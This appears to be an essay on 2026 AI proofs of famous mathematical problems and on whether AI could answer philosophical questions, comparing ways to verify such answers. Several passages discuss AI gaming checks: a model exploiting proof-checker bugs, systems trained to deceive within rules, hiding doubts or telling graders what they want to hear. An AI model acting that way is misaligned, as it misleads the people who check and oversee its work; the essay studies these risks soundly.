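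The fourth check guards against bugs in the checkers. Joachim Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others too. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that a model might exploit one instead of proving what it was asked to prove. Breitner had not seen a model try this unless someone told it to. His checker and one other come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound.

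An AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, but experts cannot yet follow the proof. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. At 20 pages a day, it would take more than eight years to read. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that it will take years to extract the main ideas.

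In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that people must be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. By that standard, Alpöge's code is not a proof. This dispute is partly about a word, because code that passes these checks shows that the hypothesis is true whatever we call it. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians wanted more than confirmation that the hypothesis is true. Most already believed it and hoped that a proof would teach them something new about numbers.

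### Answers that experts can follow

The invariant subspace problem had a much shorter solution. When a globe spins, every point on its surface moves except the two poles, and the line through them stays where it is. Similarly, any linear transformation of a complex space with finitely many dimensions carries at least one line through the origin into itself. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that this fact is a basic tool of algebra because it lets people break a complicated transformation into simpler pieces.

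Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar holds in infinitely many dimensions. A Hilbert space is a space with lengths and angles, like ordinary space, but it can have infinitely many dimensions. A bounded operator is a linear transformation that never stretches anything by more than some fixed factor. The question was whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must carry some smaller part of the space into itself. (The space has to be complex and "separable", which roughly means not too large. The part has to be a closed subspace, meaning one that contains all its own limit points, and it has to be more than the single point at the origin.)

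In December 2026 Anthropic published a proof that the answer is no. An unreleased Claude model found an operator that leaves no such subspace unchanged, and Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved its presentation. The Lean version has fewer than 4,000 lines.

*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, describes an independent check. The auditors rebuilt the proof from its source files and ran it through three checkers. They also confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces, because Per Enflo and Charles Read had already found counterexamples in the 1980s on more general spaces, where angles need not be defined. To test the proof further, they deleted the word "closed" from the statement. This makes the claim false, because every operator has a non-closed invariant subspace,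 and the altered proof failed as expected.

The result also settled a disagreement between people. In 2023 Enflo and Charles Neville had each posted a paper claiming the answer was yes, so both papers must contain a mistake. Experts can follow Claude's argument, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea has published a step-by-step explanation of how the operator works.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart in a very large set of points. Four points at the corners of a square with sides one unit long give four such pairs. If you squash the square into a diamond until one diagonal is also one unit long, you get five. Erdős conjectured, roughly, that the number of pairs can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in *OpenAI shifts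 the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) that nine outside mathematicians had verified the model's proof.

In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) calls this the first time a language model resolved a somewhat famous problem. The Riemann proof came exactly six months later. In between, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster later announced a stronger one.

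Not every announcement of this kind has held up. Novaknown reports that the mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to Erdős's problems, of which 14 were already in earlier papers. OpenAI also withdrew three of its October papers within a day because of a sign error. But these corrections show a strength of mathematics, where people can find such mistakes quickly and agree that they are mistakes.

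### Hard questions that were not closed

The achievements of AI systems do not show that they have answered questions closed to human minds. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, for example, anyone who understands the question can understand the answer "yes".

The proof is a better candidate for something beyond us, since nobody understands it yet. But Alpöge's code depends directly only on Mathlib, so it must define any new concept in terms of others that trace back to definitions people wrote. A human could learn each step. There may be far too many steps to keep in mind, but that is a problem of length. The proof contains nothing like the chemist's idea of a gap, which the continuous-thinkers in McGinn's parable could never form.

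A computer could in principle find any Lean proof by brute force. Such a proof is a finite string of symbols, so the computer could list every possible string, starting with the shortest, and check each one. It would eventually reach a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if one exists. This is hopeless in practice, because 50 symbols give about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 characters, but it shows that the obstacle is the size of the search. Nobody can describe a similar list that would be sure to include the explanation of consciousness in a form a computer could recognise.

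People might also have found a proof without AI. Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis without AI, and the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted it hours after Alpöge's announcement. Readers using AI models soon reported problems in the draft, according to Leo Torres, and mathematicians were still working through it in late November.

McGinn could add that he would expect a machine trained on human writing to do well in mathematics in particular. A system could be far better than us at seeing how parts combine and still be unable to think in any other way.

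The results do weaken one argument for closure. McGinn lists a lack of progress over generations among the signs that a question is a mystery. The Riemann hypothesis resisted proof for 167 years, and even experts misjudged how close a proof was. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Long failure is therefore weaker evidence of closure than it may seem, at least when a question is clear and people have partial results to build on, though philosophers have less clear questions and fewer partial results.

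The proof could provide more direct evidence about concepts. In March 2026 Tao said that mathematicians value problems like this one partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between two distant areas. If people find a new type of mathematics in those 17 million lines, it will show that a machine can help originate an important concept that humans had missed, though one they could still learn. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which suggests that at least much of the proof connects existing ideas.

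### How well models imitate philosophers

In 2023 Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser published an early test in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, then asked both the model and Dennett ten philosophical questions. For each question, participants tried to pick Dennett's answer from a set that also included four of the model's. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work succeeded 51 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing and the 80 per cent the researchers had predicted. The result was impressive for the time, but the model was imitating a philosopher whose books it had been trained on.

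Pizzochero and Dellaferrera tested imitation on a larger scale by having a model impersonate physicists and philosophers. They used a survey on scientific realism, the view that science describes the world as it really is. In the survey, 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated each of 30 statements from 0 (entirely mistaken) to 100 (full agreement). Some statements favoured realism, such as "Electrons exist", and others favoured instrumentalism, the view that theories are only tools for predicting and controlling what we observe.

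For each of the 535 people, the researchers wrote a short description and told a model to answer as that person. The physicists' descriptions covered only their work, such as an experimental physicist in applied research who had spent three years on nuclear and particle physics. The philosophers' descriptions also named the position they preferred in the debate. The researchers used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, because OpenAI had released it before the survey appeared, so its training text could not have included the results.

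| | Physicists | Philosophers of science |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the human and model means | 8.4 points | 8.9 points |
| Statements with a gap of less than 10 points | 21 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Largest gap on any statement | 24.6 points | 21.4 points |
| How much larger the standard deviation of the human answers was, on average | 14.7 points | 12.2 points |
| How much more the humans favoured realism | 7.7 points | 5.6 points |
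| How much more coherent the model's answers were, on a scale from 0 to 50 | 7.7 points | 5.0 points |

For the physicists, the gap was smallest on "Electrons exist", at 0.3 points. It was largest on the statement that general relativity is a tool for making predictions and does not reveal an underlying order of nature. The model also reproduced some differences between the groups. Its physicists were more inclined to realism than its philosophers, as in the real groups, but by a smaller margin.

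The averages hide a large difference in how the answers were distributed. On many statements, people disagreed or felt strongly, so their answers were spread evenly across the scale or bunched at one end. The model's answers clustered around a middle value. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera acknowledge that the model can match a particular individual poorly. A model that gave everyone roughly the average opinion would do well on the first line of the table while missing most of the disagreement. In the later study by Shi and Haupt, models also overstated agreement among specialists in the same subject.

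The model's higher coherence score may also be less of an achievement than it sounds. The score falls the more a person's answers vary, apparently after the scores for instrumentalist statements are reversed. If so, someone who answered 50 to every statement would get a perfect score without holding any philosophical position. The model's answers varied less than the human ones, which could explain at least part of its lead.

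The test has a more basic limitation as evidence about closure, which is that a model scores higher by matching human opinion. A mind that had discovered the truth about something humans cannot grasp would presumably give answers that few humans give, and so score low.

### A test with right answers and disputed ones

Some philosophical tasks have right answers. In *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024), Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues separate those tasks from the disputed ones. In Newcomb's original problem, you can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if a very reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both.

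Causal decision theorists say you should take both boxes, because the predictor has already acted and nothing you do now can change what is inside. Evidential decision theorists say you should take only the opaque box, because people who do so nearly always find the million. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1960s.

The dataset by Oesterheld and colleagues has one set of questions with answers that both sides accept, such as what a given theory recommends in a particular case, and another set on which the two sides disagree. They found that models that did better on the first set tended to be more favourable to evidential decision theory on the second.

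This could be because better reasoners see the truth, as a supporter of evidential decision theory might say, or because the more capable models learned from different text or had different training in how to answer. In mathematics we could ask such a model for a proof and check it. On this question it could give us only an argument, and causal decision theorists already know the arguments and reject them.

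### Whether AI has settled a philosophical question

Philosophy has had no event like the certification of the Riemann proof, and it is hard to see how it could have one at present. Before anyone could run the four checks on an answer about free will, philosophers would have to agree on a precise statement of the question and on the premises from which a proof could start. They have not agreed on the question, and part of the dispute is about what "free" means. Without such agreement, a correct answer could already exist somewhere in the enormous amount of philosophical text that models write, and no one would be able to recognise it.

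The tests described above cannot show whether this has happened, because none of them involved experts judging the quality of a new position produced by a model. The Dennett experiment and the two survey studies compared models with people whose views were already known, and the decision-theory questions concern theories that philosophers had worked out long before.

A philosophical position from an AI would be impressive if philosophers had missed it and found it hard to dismiss once they saw it. Novelty alone would not mean much, because it is easy to produce a position that nobody has held, for instance by combining a theory of meaning with an unrelated theory of time. It would be hard to judge whether an AI had answered the question, but people could judge fairly well whether it had found an impressive position, by seeing whether specialists who did not know where the argument came from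 found it new and worth replying to.

### Will philosophical skill come with general ability?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones is widening. Williams similarly suggests that the kind of intelligence the Riemann proof required may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. If so, models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Williams also takes seriously the opposite possibility, that the proof is a sign of approaching superintelligence.

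One reason to expect AI to make more progress in mathematics than in philosophy is that developers can automatically check proofs during training, but not theories of free will.

Even within mathematics, there may be a gap between correctness and illumination. Alpöge and Claude produced a proof that satisfied every checker, but Alpöge said that he could not produce anything readable. A proof checker tests whether each step follows, but not whether the argument is illuminating. Illumination is much closer to what philosophers want from an explanation of consciousness or meaning. The invariant subspace proof shows that a proof can be both correct and illuminating, though it was thousands of times shorter than Alpöge and Claude's.

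There is also a good case that AI's philosophical skill will improve along with its other skills. Much of what philosophers do is closer to mathematics than their disagreements suggest, because they look for contradictions, hidden assumptions and counterexamples. For example, many philosophers once held that knowledge is justified true belief. But if someone looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, their belief about the time is true and they have a good reason for it, yet most people would say they don't know the time. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a very short paper with counterexamples of this sort, and most philosophers accepted that the theory had failed. A system that is good at finding counterexamples in mathematics might well be good at finding them in philosophy.

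Humans are also an encouraging precedent, because we do advanced mathematics and philosophy with abilities that evolved for other purposes. If general intelligence was enough to get people this far in philosophy, more of it might take a machine further. McGinn and Chomsky would reply that a mind brilliant at mathematics could still be poor at philosophy. But today's models can prove theorems, write essays and discuss ethics, so their abilities are at least not confined to mathematics.

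AI systems will therefore probably become much better at the parts of philosophy that consist of working out what follows from what. They could help most with questions that turn out to be confusions. If the ordinary concept of free will contains a contradiction, for example, a system good at deriving consequences might find it, and people could check the derivation.

A system that could derive every consequence of every premise would not settle most philosophical disputes. As Chalmers observed, philosophical arguments nearly always have a premise that an opponent can reject without giving up much. The system would show each side what its view commits it to, and some people would change their minds, but others would accept the consequences, as philosophers often do. And if McGinn is right about consciousness, no one could derive the explanation from premises that humans can understand, because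 none of those premises would contain the concept the explanation depends on.

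## How to tell whether a machine's philosophical answer is right

Because philosophy has no proof checker, people would need some other way to recognise a correct answer from an AI system.

Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, compares philosophy with other subjects whose answers are hard to check. In 2025, people could not yet test a forecast about 2027, but they could check how well the same forecaster had done on shorter or earlier forecasts. Carlsmith thinks we never get this kind of feedback in philosophy, especially in ethics. We can find out when philosophers came to agree about something, but not whether they were right.

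Bad philosophy is harder to spot than a badly drawn hand, even for experts. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, illustrates this in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024). Image generators at the time often drew hands with four or six fingers. Anyone could see the mistake, so developers could tell whether they were fixing it, and Dai later noted that the hands had become much better.

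### Machines that grade better machines

Bentham's Bulldog proposes what he calls an escalating ladder. The idea is that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Many philosophers can tell that the British philosopher Derek Parfit did excellent work, for example, though they could not have done it themselves. The ladder would work like this:

1. Human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, and developers adjust the systems to earn better grades.
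2. The systems become somewhat better at philosophy than the people grading them.
3. These systems grade the next generation, which becomes somewhat better again.
4. Each new generation grades the one after it.

The graders are supposed to reward good reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusion. But Bentham's Bulldog lets them treat a sufficiently wrong conclusion, such as that the Earth is flat, as a sign that the reasoning went wrong somewhere.

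The ladder works only if graders can always recognise philosophy slightly better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be a bit surprising if this ability suddenly failed. But we have seen it only in humans, whose abilities cover a fairly narrow range.

Mistakes could also build up. Suppose each generation has a 95 per cent chance of choosing successors that are better, not just more impressive. The chance of doing so twenty times in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. A later generation might correct an earlier mistake, but graders chosen for their poor judgment of arguments seem more likely to pass it on.

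In a comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai also doubts that human grades are reliable when a superhuman system is trained to earn them. Training favours whatever raises the grade. If philosophers are slightly too impressed by confident prose or clever examples, a system trained for long enough will probably learn to produce them, and its grades will rise without its philosophy improving.

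Even honest and accurate grades might not lead to the truth. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ideal follower of Kant may be as good a philosopher as the ideal utilitarian, who thinks we should do whatever produces the most well-being. If so, better reasoning could lead to several different conclusions. He replies that people with enough skill in biology can see that evolution is true, and people with enough skill in philosophy may be able to see that some moral theories are true. That could be right, but today's most skilled philosophers still disagree about most of the big questions, so any such level of skill is probably above theirs.

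Carlsmith hopes *scalable oversight* will help. This means using AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone, for example by having two systems debate and point out flaws in each other's arguments. Dai thinks this may be unusually difficult in philosophy. A proof can end a mathematical debate, but a philosophical one may never be settled, however many rounds it runs.

### Testing ways of reasoning where the answers are known

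The researcher Carl Shulman described another approach in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. We would find out which ways of reasoning work best on questions whose answers we can check, then apply them to philosophical questions whose answers we can't check.

Anthropic already trains its models partly by writing rules in ordinary language and having a model judge which of two replies follows them better. Shulman suggests doing this with rules of good reasoning, such as asking whether you would accept the same argument if it favoured the other side.

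Some rules of this kind have made a large difference in science. About half the findings in prestigious journals may hold up when other researchers repeat the work, partly because scientists can choose how to analyse their data after seeing it. For a Registered Report, the journal decides before the results exist whether to publish the study. According to Shulman, Registered Reports hold up about as well as they should.

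The plan, including some details that Bentham's Bulldog adds, has five steps:

1. Train several AI systems to follow different rules. One might give more weight to intuitions, for example, and another to simple theories.
2. See which system does best in subjects such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. Keep the winning rules few and simple, so that nobody can smuggle in the answers they want.
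4. Train a system to deceive people while obeying the rules, and strengthen the rules until it fails.
5. Ask a system that follows these rules the philosophical questions.

Shulman also suggests tests that are closer to philosophy because the evidence is less decisive. Researchers could give a system only the information available in 1900 and see whether it anticipates quantum mechanics. But he points out that history offers few independent tests of this sort. For example, developers who correct a system's answers about quantum mechanics also give it a hint about nuclear weapons.

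The main weakness of the plan is that rules which work equally well on every question we can check may disagree about the rest. Consider these two:

- Trust a strong intuition until there is evidence against it.
- Trust a strong intuition until there is evidence against it, but only on subjects where such evidence could turn up.

One system could trust its intuitions on every question, while another trusts them only on questions where evidence could turn up. The two would get the same score on any test with known answers. But if no evidence could ever turn up about whether free will requires the power to choose otherwise, the first system would trust its intuition on this and the second would not. This is like Kripke's puzzle about the plus sign, in which all of a person's past sums fit two different rules. We could prefer the first system's rule because it is simpler, but we also can't check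 whether simplicity is a guide to the truth in philosophy.

Bentham's Bulldog sees a related problem, which is that a system could win the competition and still be wrong about ethics. Success in science may depend mostly on finding simple theories that fit the data, while ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

How serious these problems are depends partly on how different philosophy is from other subjects. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) considers the view of Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, that philosophy is a science much like the others, with methods not starkly different from theirs, and that it advances through thousands of small contributions. If he is right, AI systems that can do the other sciences should be able to do philosophy too. But the post concludes, without much confidence, that Dai is more likely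 to be right than Williamson.

Shulman's plan seems most promising for disputes that rest partly on factual mistakes. He gives the example of people who argued against admitting women to certain professions by claiming that women did not want to enter them. As he says, if that had been true, there would have been no need to keep them out. Better reasoning about facts would expose errors like this. It might also clear up parts of the dispute about free will, such as how the brain makes decisions, but it is less clear that it would tell us what "free" should mean.

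### Agreement among independent systems

Another suggestion is to ask several systems and trust the answer they agree on. Suppose five systems each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a two-answer question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

So the majority is right about 68 per cent of the time. All five systems are right 7.8 per cent of the time (0.6⁵) and all five are wrong 1.0 per cent of the time (0.4⁵), so a unanimous answer is right about 88 per cent of the time (7.8/8.8). With 101 such systems, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

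These gains disappear if the systems make the same mistakes. Suppose all five learned from one influential book that is right 60 per cent of the time, and always repeat what it says. They always agree, but are right no more often than the book. The table also shows what happens if they repeat the book on half the questions, chosen at random, and answer the rest independently.

| How the five systems answer | Majority is right | All five agree | Unanimous answer is right |
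|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 68% | 9% | 88% |
| From the same book on half the questions | 64% | 54% | 62% |
| Always from the same book | 60% | 100% | 60% |

In the middle row the systems are unanimous six times as often as independent systems would be, but their unanimity means very little.

Current AI systems share many of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two replies was better, using pairs for which they already had a trusted answer. They measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the models always err together. If *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

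*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For ten judges built from five small models, the correlation was 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. For three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, it was 0.56, so the three were worth only about 1.4. Hossain and colleagues caution that this figure describes lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

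The three leading models were right more than 90 per cent of the time, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using models from different companies did not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models share more errors. The most capable systems may therefore be the least independent, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to consult several of them.

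In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time, on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 per cent, but the vote often failed to pick that model's answer. Similarly, if one system out of many solved a philosophical problem, a majority vote might reject its answer.

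Models can agree unanimously and still be wrong. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared a classic reasoning task with a version that had the same structure but a different form. Models that reasoned before answering agreed with one another on both versions, but on the unfamiliar one their near-total agreement was mostly on wrong answers.

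In all these studies the researchers already knew the right answers, so they could see which mistakes the models shared. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes before relying on a vote. We have no such set for the disputed questions of philosophy. We could use ones with agreed answers, such as whether someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock knows the time, but models could do well on those and still share a mistake about consciousness.

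Language models could agree on a philosophical answer because most of them learn from much the same human writing. If several companies also train their models to deny being conscious, the models' agreement on this reflects the companies' training choices.

Shulman is more hopeful about agreement. He expects that if people of every party and religion trained AI systems to predict events accurately, and then found out what those systems took to be true, the results would match. He compares this to scientists of different religions agreeing about when the dinosaurs lived. We have good reason to trust agreement about dinosaurs, because scientists who got the dates wrong would have learned so from fossils. If AI systems all picked up the same mistake about free will, there would be no similar evidence to reveal it.

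### The case for optimism

Bentham's Bulldog recognises most of these problems and is still fairly optimistic. He thinks there is perhaps a 60 per cent chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He does not say when this might happen, and his estimate does not cover questions about consciousness, free will or the meaning of words. He adds that even systems that miss the right moral answers would probably get closer to them than humans do.

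He gives three general reasons. Philosophers mostly don't need experiments, so machines could make progress quickly. People already know many things that they can't directly verify, so machines could presumably know such things too. And if we can't yet think of a reliable way to train machines in philosophy, more advanced AI systems might find one.

We can know some things that we cannot observe. For example, we know that stars still exist after they have moved beyond the observable part of the universe. Bentham's Bulldog also claims to know that a leprechaun did not appear in his bedroom two minutes ago and then vanish. He thinks people have similar knowledge in philosophy, such as that the external world is real. Developers can also deliberately train AI systems to be good at philosophy, whereas evolution did not select humans for that ability.

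These examples show that knowledge can go beyond what we can verify, but they are mostly things that almost everyone already believes. If a machine copied whatever lets us know them, it might know as much philosophy as we do, or somewhat more. That would not mean it could answer questions that we have failed to answer with those same abilities.

Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that the third reason may be circular, because a system might already have to be good at philosophy to design a reliable way of training others. He also accepts that careful reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more consistent, so a system that started from false assumptions would reach consistent but false conclusions.

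He suggests combining the methods and trusting the answers they agree on. This would help if the methods failed for different reasons. But all of them would probably use systems trained on human writing and rely at some point on human ideas of good reasoning, so they could easily fail together.

### Do we know how philosophy makes progress?

Dai's main worry is about *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophy is and how it works. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he says that solving metaphilosophy would mean understanding philosophical reasoning as well as we understand mathematical reasoning. He thinks we are far from that, and that we therefore can't be confident that we could train a machine to do philosophy or check whether it has learned to.

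In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai compares philosophy to an unusual kind of computer that can change its earlier output. The computer solves a problem if it eventually writes down the right answer and never changes it. Someone watching could never be sure this had happened, because the computer might still change its answer. Similarly, philosophers may have already reached the truth about free will, or they may be about to find an objection that overturns their current answer.

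We might try to train an AI system to imitate philosophers. Dai divides what they do into three parts to show why this could fail:

- They come up with new ideas and arguments.
- They evaluate the ideas and arguments they already have.
- They gradually change how they do both, in response to past arguments.

A system might learn from examples how to evaluate arguments. But there are few examples of important new ideas, and nobody can record the gradual changes that happen inside philosophers' heads. A system could therefore match philosophers for a long time and then settle on answers they would never have reached. Dai sees no good way to rule this out without a better understanding of what philosophers are doing.

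Dai contrasts this with mathematics and science. Logic and set theory give an exact account of what counts as a proof. Science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule for learning from evidence that favours the simplest computer programs that fit the data. Dai says both are far from perfect, but philosophy has nothing close to them.

We may not need a theory of good philosophical reasoning before we can judge a machine's answers. People recognised good proofs for more than two thousand years before anyone had a modern definition of proof. But mathematicians could usually agree on whether a proof worked, so they had something reliable to build a theory from. Philosophers agree much less often about whether an argument succeeds.

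Dai argues that poor philosophy can be hard to recognise, and he fears that people will have little defence against AI systems that are very good at making bad arguments persuasive. One commenter on his post about hands disagrees, saying that we would notice if AI systems were bad at philosophy and would not rely on them, just as we would not use an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. That might be true only when the incompetence is obvious.

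A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) suggests that there may be no right way to do philosophy, only habits that depend on our nature and surroundings. Wei Dai, who wrote the post, accepts that this is possible. If so, some questions might have no right answer for a machine to find, which is quite different from having answers that are closed to human minds.

Dai has also suggested that efforts to make AI safe could make it worse at philosophy. Developers try to *align* AI systems, which means getting them to do what people want. But philosophers disagree about what values are, so a system that reasoned well should be unsure about this too. It could not be certain that it ought to do what people want, because there might, for example, be objective moral truths that sometimes required it to do otherwise.

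Training might discourage a system from expressing such doubts, or from having them at all. Dai thinks the system could come to firmly deny that objective moral truths exist, because that view is most compatible with obedience, or it could learn to hide its doubts. In either case, its answers to ethical questions would partly reflect what its developers needed it to believe. When Dai made this argument, he was unsure how much weight to give it. One possible solution is to have some systems study philosophy and others follow people's instructions, but it is unclear whether that would avoid the conflict.

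### Being able to do philosophy and being disposed to do it

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is less worried than Dai about whether advanced AI systems will be able to do philosophy. He distinguishes between the *capability* to do what he calls human-like philosophy well, meaning the kind that humans would endorse on reflection, and the *disposition* to actually do philosophy that way. We would want an advanced AI system to have both.

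He expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the capability by default, since a system that is better than humans at everything is better at this too. He thinks disposition is the harder part. His main example is manipulation. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but we are less sure about emotional rhetoric. An AI system that could predict exactly how we would react to each of its sentences would face many stranger cases. It might know precisely how thoughtful people would extend the idea of manipulation to these cases, yet not be guided by that knowledge.

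The difference between what a system can do and what it will do matters for every method of checking, because an exam tests what a system can do when it is trying to pass. A system could reason very well on all the questions we can grade and then tell us what we most want to hear on the others. Carlsmith suggests examining how a system reaches its answers as well as the answers themselves, and studying how its reasoning changes when it moves from familiar questions to new ones. This could expose a system that is trying to please us, but it would be less useful if the system were sincere and mistaken.

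Carlsmith calls this philosophy "human-like" rather than "correct" because he suspects that some questions, especially in ethics, have no objectively correct answer. For example, he asks whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be several reasonable ways to extend our present moral ideas to this case, and we may still care that an AI system does it our way.

This aim is sensible for ethics but poorly suited to questions that are closed to us. If human minds can't form the concept that explains consciousness, no amount of reflection would lead us to endorse the explanation on its merits. A system that did only human-like philosophy would have to leave that explanation out or give us the nearest one we could accept.

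### When the judges cannot understand the answer

If a question is closed to humans, the people who set up these methods cannot understand the right answer. How much this matters depends on why they can't.

A ladder of judges, each able to recognise a slightly better one, might work for an answer that is merely too long or complicated for us to follow. A child who can follow a checkmate in two moves may be able to recognise a slightly better player, who can recognise a better one still, until we reach someone who can follow a checkmate in ten.

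A missing concept is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the continuous-thinkers in McGinn's parable set up a ladder to find out why objects can be compressed, and the human chemist is one of the candidates. Her claim that solid objects are full of gaps sounds as absurd to them as a flat Earth does to us, so they may grade her down for bad reasoning. They will prefer candidates who reason as they do, and those candidates will then choose the next generation. A later generation might come up with the idea of a gap by chance, but the ladder does not make this more likely, and candidates who have the idea may well be rejected.

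Shulman's plan has the large advantage that the judges don't need to understand the answer. But it gives them less direct evidence than the continuous-thinkers had for trusting the chemist. Her successful predictions came from the theory they couldn't understand, while a machine that won Shulman's competition would have earned its reputation on other subjects.

The wrong kind of mind could also win the competition. McGinn imagined creatures who were good at philosophy but slow at physics. They would probably lose to a machine that was brilliant at physics but had no more insight into consciousness than we do.

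The plan would be more convincing if the philosophical answer made predictions of its own. A theory of consciousness might predict what people will report when a surgeon stimulates a part of the brain in a new way. It is harder to think of a prediction that would distinguish between the main theories of free will, since their supporters can agree about everything a person will do.

Judges can also check whether several systems agree without understanding the answer, but agreement can mislead them badly. If the way human minds work tends to push us towards a wrong answer, systems that learn from our writing may be pushed the same way. Suppose each of five systems has only a 40 per cent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are otherwise independent. Agreement then makes an answer less likely to be right, and a unanimous answer is right only about 12 per cent of the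 time.

Questions closed to human minds also tend to ask how something is possible, so we would have to decide whether two explanations, perhaps in very different words, were the same, rather than just count votes for "yes" and "no". People who understood neither explanation would have to ask the machines whether the two matched.

There are so many possible explanations that independent systems would be unlikely to arrive at the same wrong one by chance. If several systems had learned nothing from human philosophy or from each other, and all explained consciousness with the same unfamiliar concept, their agreement would be much better evidence than agreement among today's language models, though it might still come from something their designs had in common. The difficulty is that each system would have to learn what the question was without reading what humans have written about it.

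## Whether people could understand the answer or should take it on trust

Suppose a machine has found the correct theory of consciousness, and we have good reason to trust it. If the theory is closed to us, reading it won't help us understand it, because our ways of forming concepts can never give us that understanding. McGinn says we could be like five-year-olds trying to understand relativity, though five-year-olds may understand it when they grow up. He also cites Locke, who thought that explaining the ultimate nature of solidity in words was as hopeless as trying to cure blindness with conversation.

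But in the same paper McGinn imagines God giving us property P "on a plate", and thinks we would then stop being puzzled about how the brain produces consciousness. This makes it sound as though being told would be enough.

The two claims are consistent because McGinn describes the gift as *per impossibile*. He imagines that we somehow have the concept of P, which he thinks could not happen. A real teacher could give us only a word for P, just as a sighted person can give a blind man the word "red".

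His remark implies that the theory would make sense to us if we had the missing concept. But physicists have the theory of quantum mechanics and still find it baffling. It is hard to see how McGinn could know that P would not be baffling too. He could define P as whatever makes the link between brain and experience intelligible, so that anyone still puzzled would not have grasped it. In that case, we could not infer from his remark how we would react to the theory a machine gave us.

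### Finding an answer and following it

Most people who learn calculus at school could never have invented it, so people can sometimes understand an answer they could not have discovered. McGinn's argument is mostly about whether we could discover on our own P, the property of the brain that he thinks explains consciousness. A teacher who already had the theory could define new terms, choose helpful examples and correct our mistakes.

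McGinn could reply that we would still have to build the concept out of materials we already have. We would, and for some concepts this seems impossible, since no definition would tell us what a bat's experience is like. But students can learn the concept of acceleration from a definition, so McGinn would need a further argument that P is more like the bat's experience than like acceleration.

If a machine taught us the theory, that would show the question had only been too hard for us to answer alone, not closed to us.

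### What four world champions learned from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn ideas that no human had found comes from AlphaZero, a chess program that taught itself to play far better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted ideas from the program that human players apparently did not have, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

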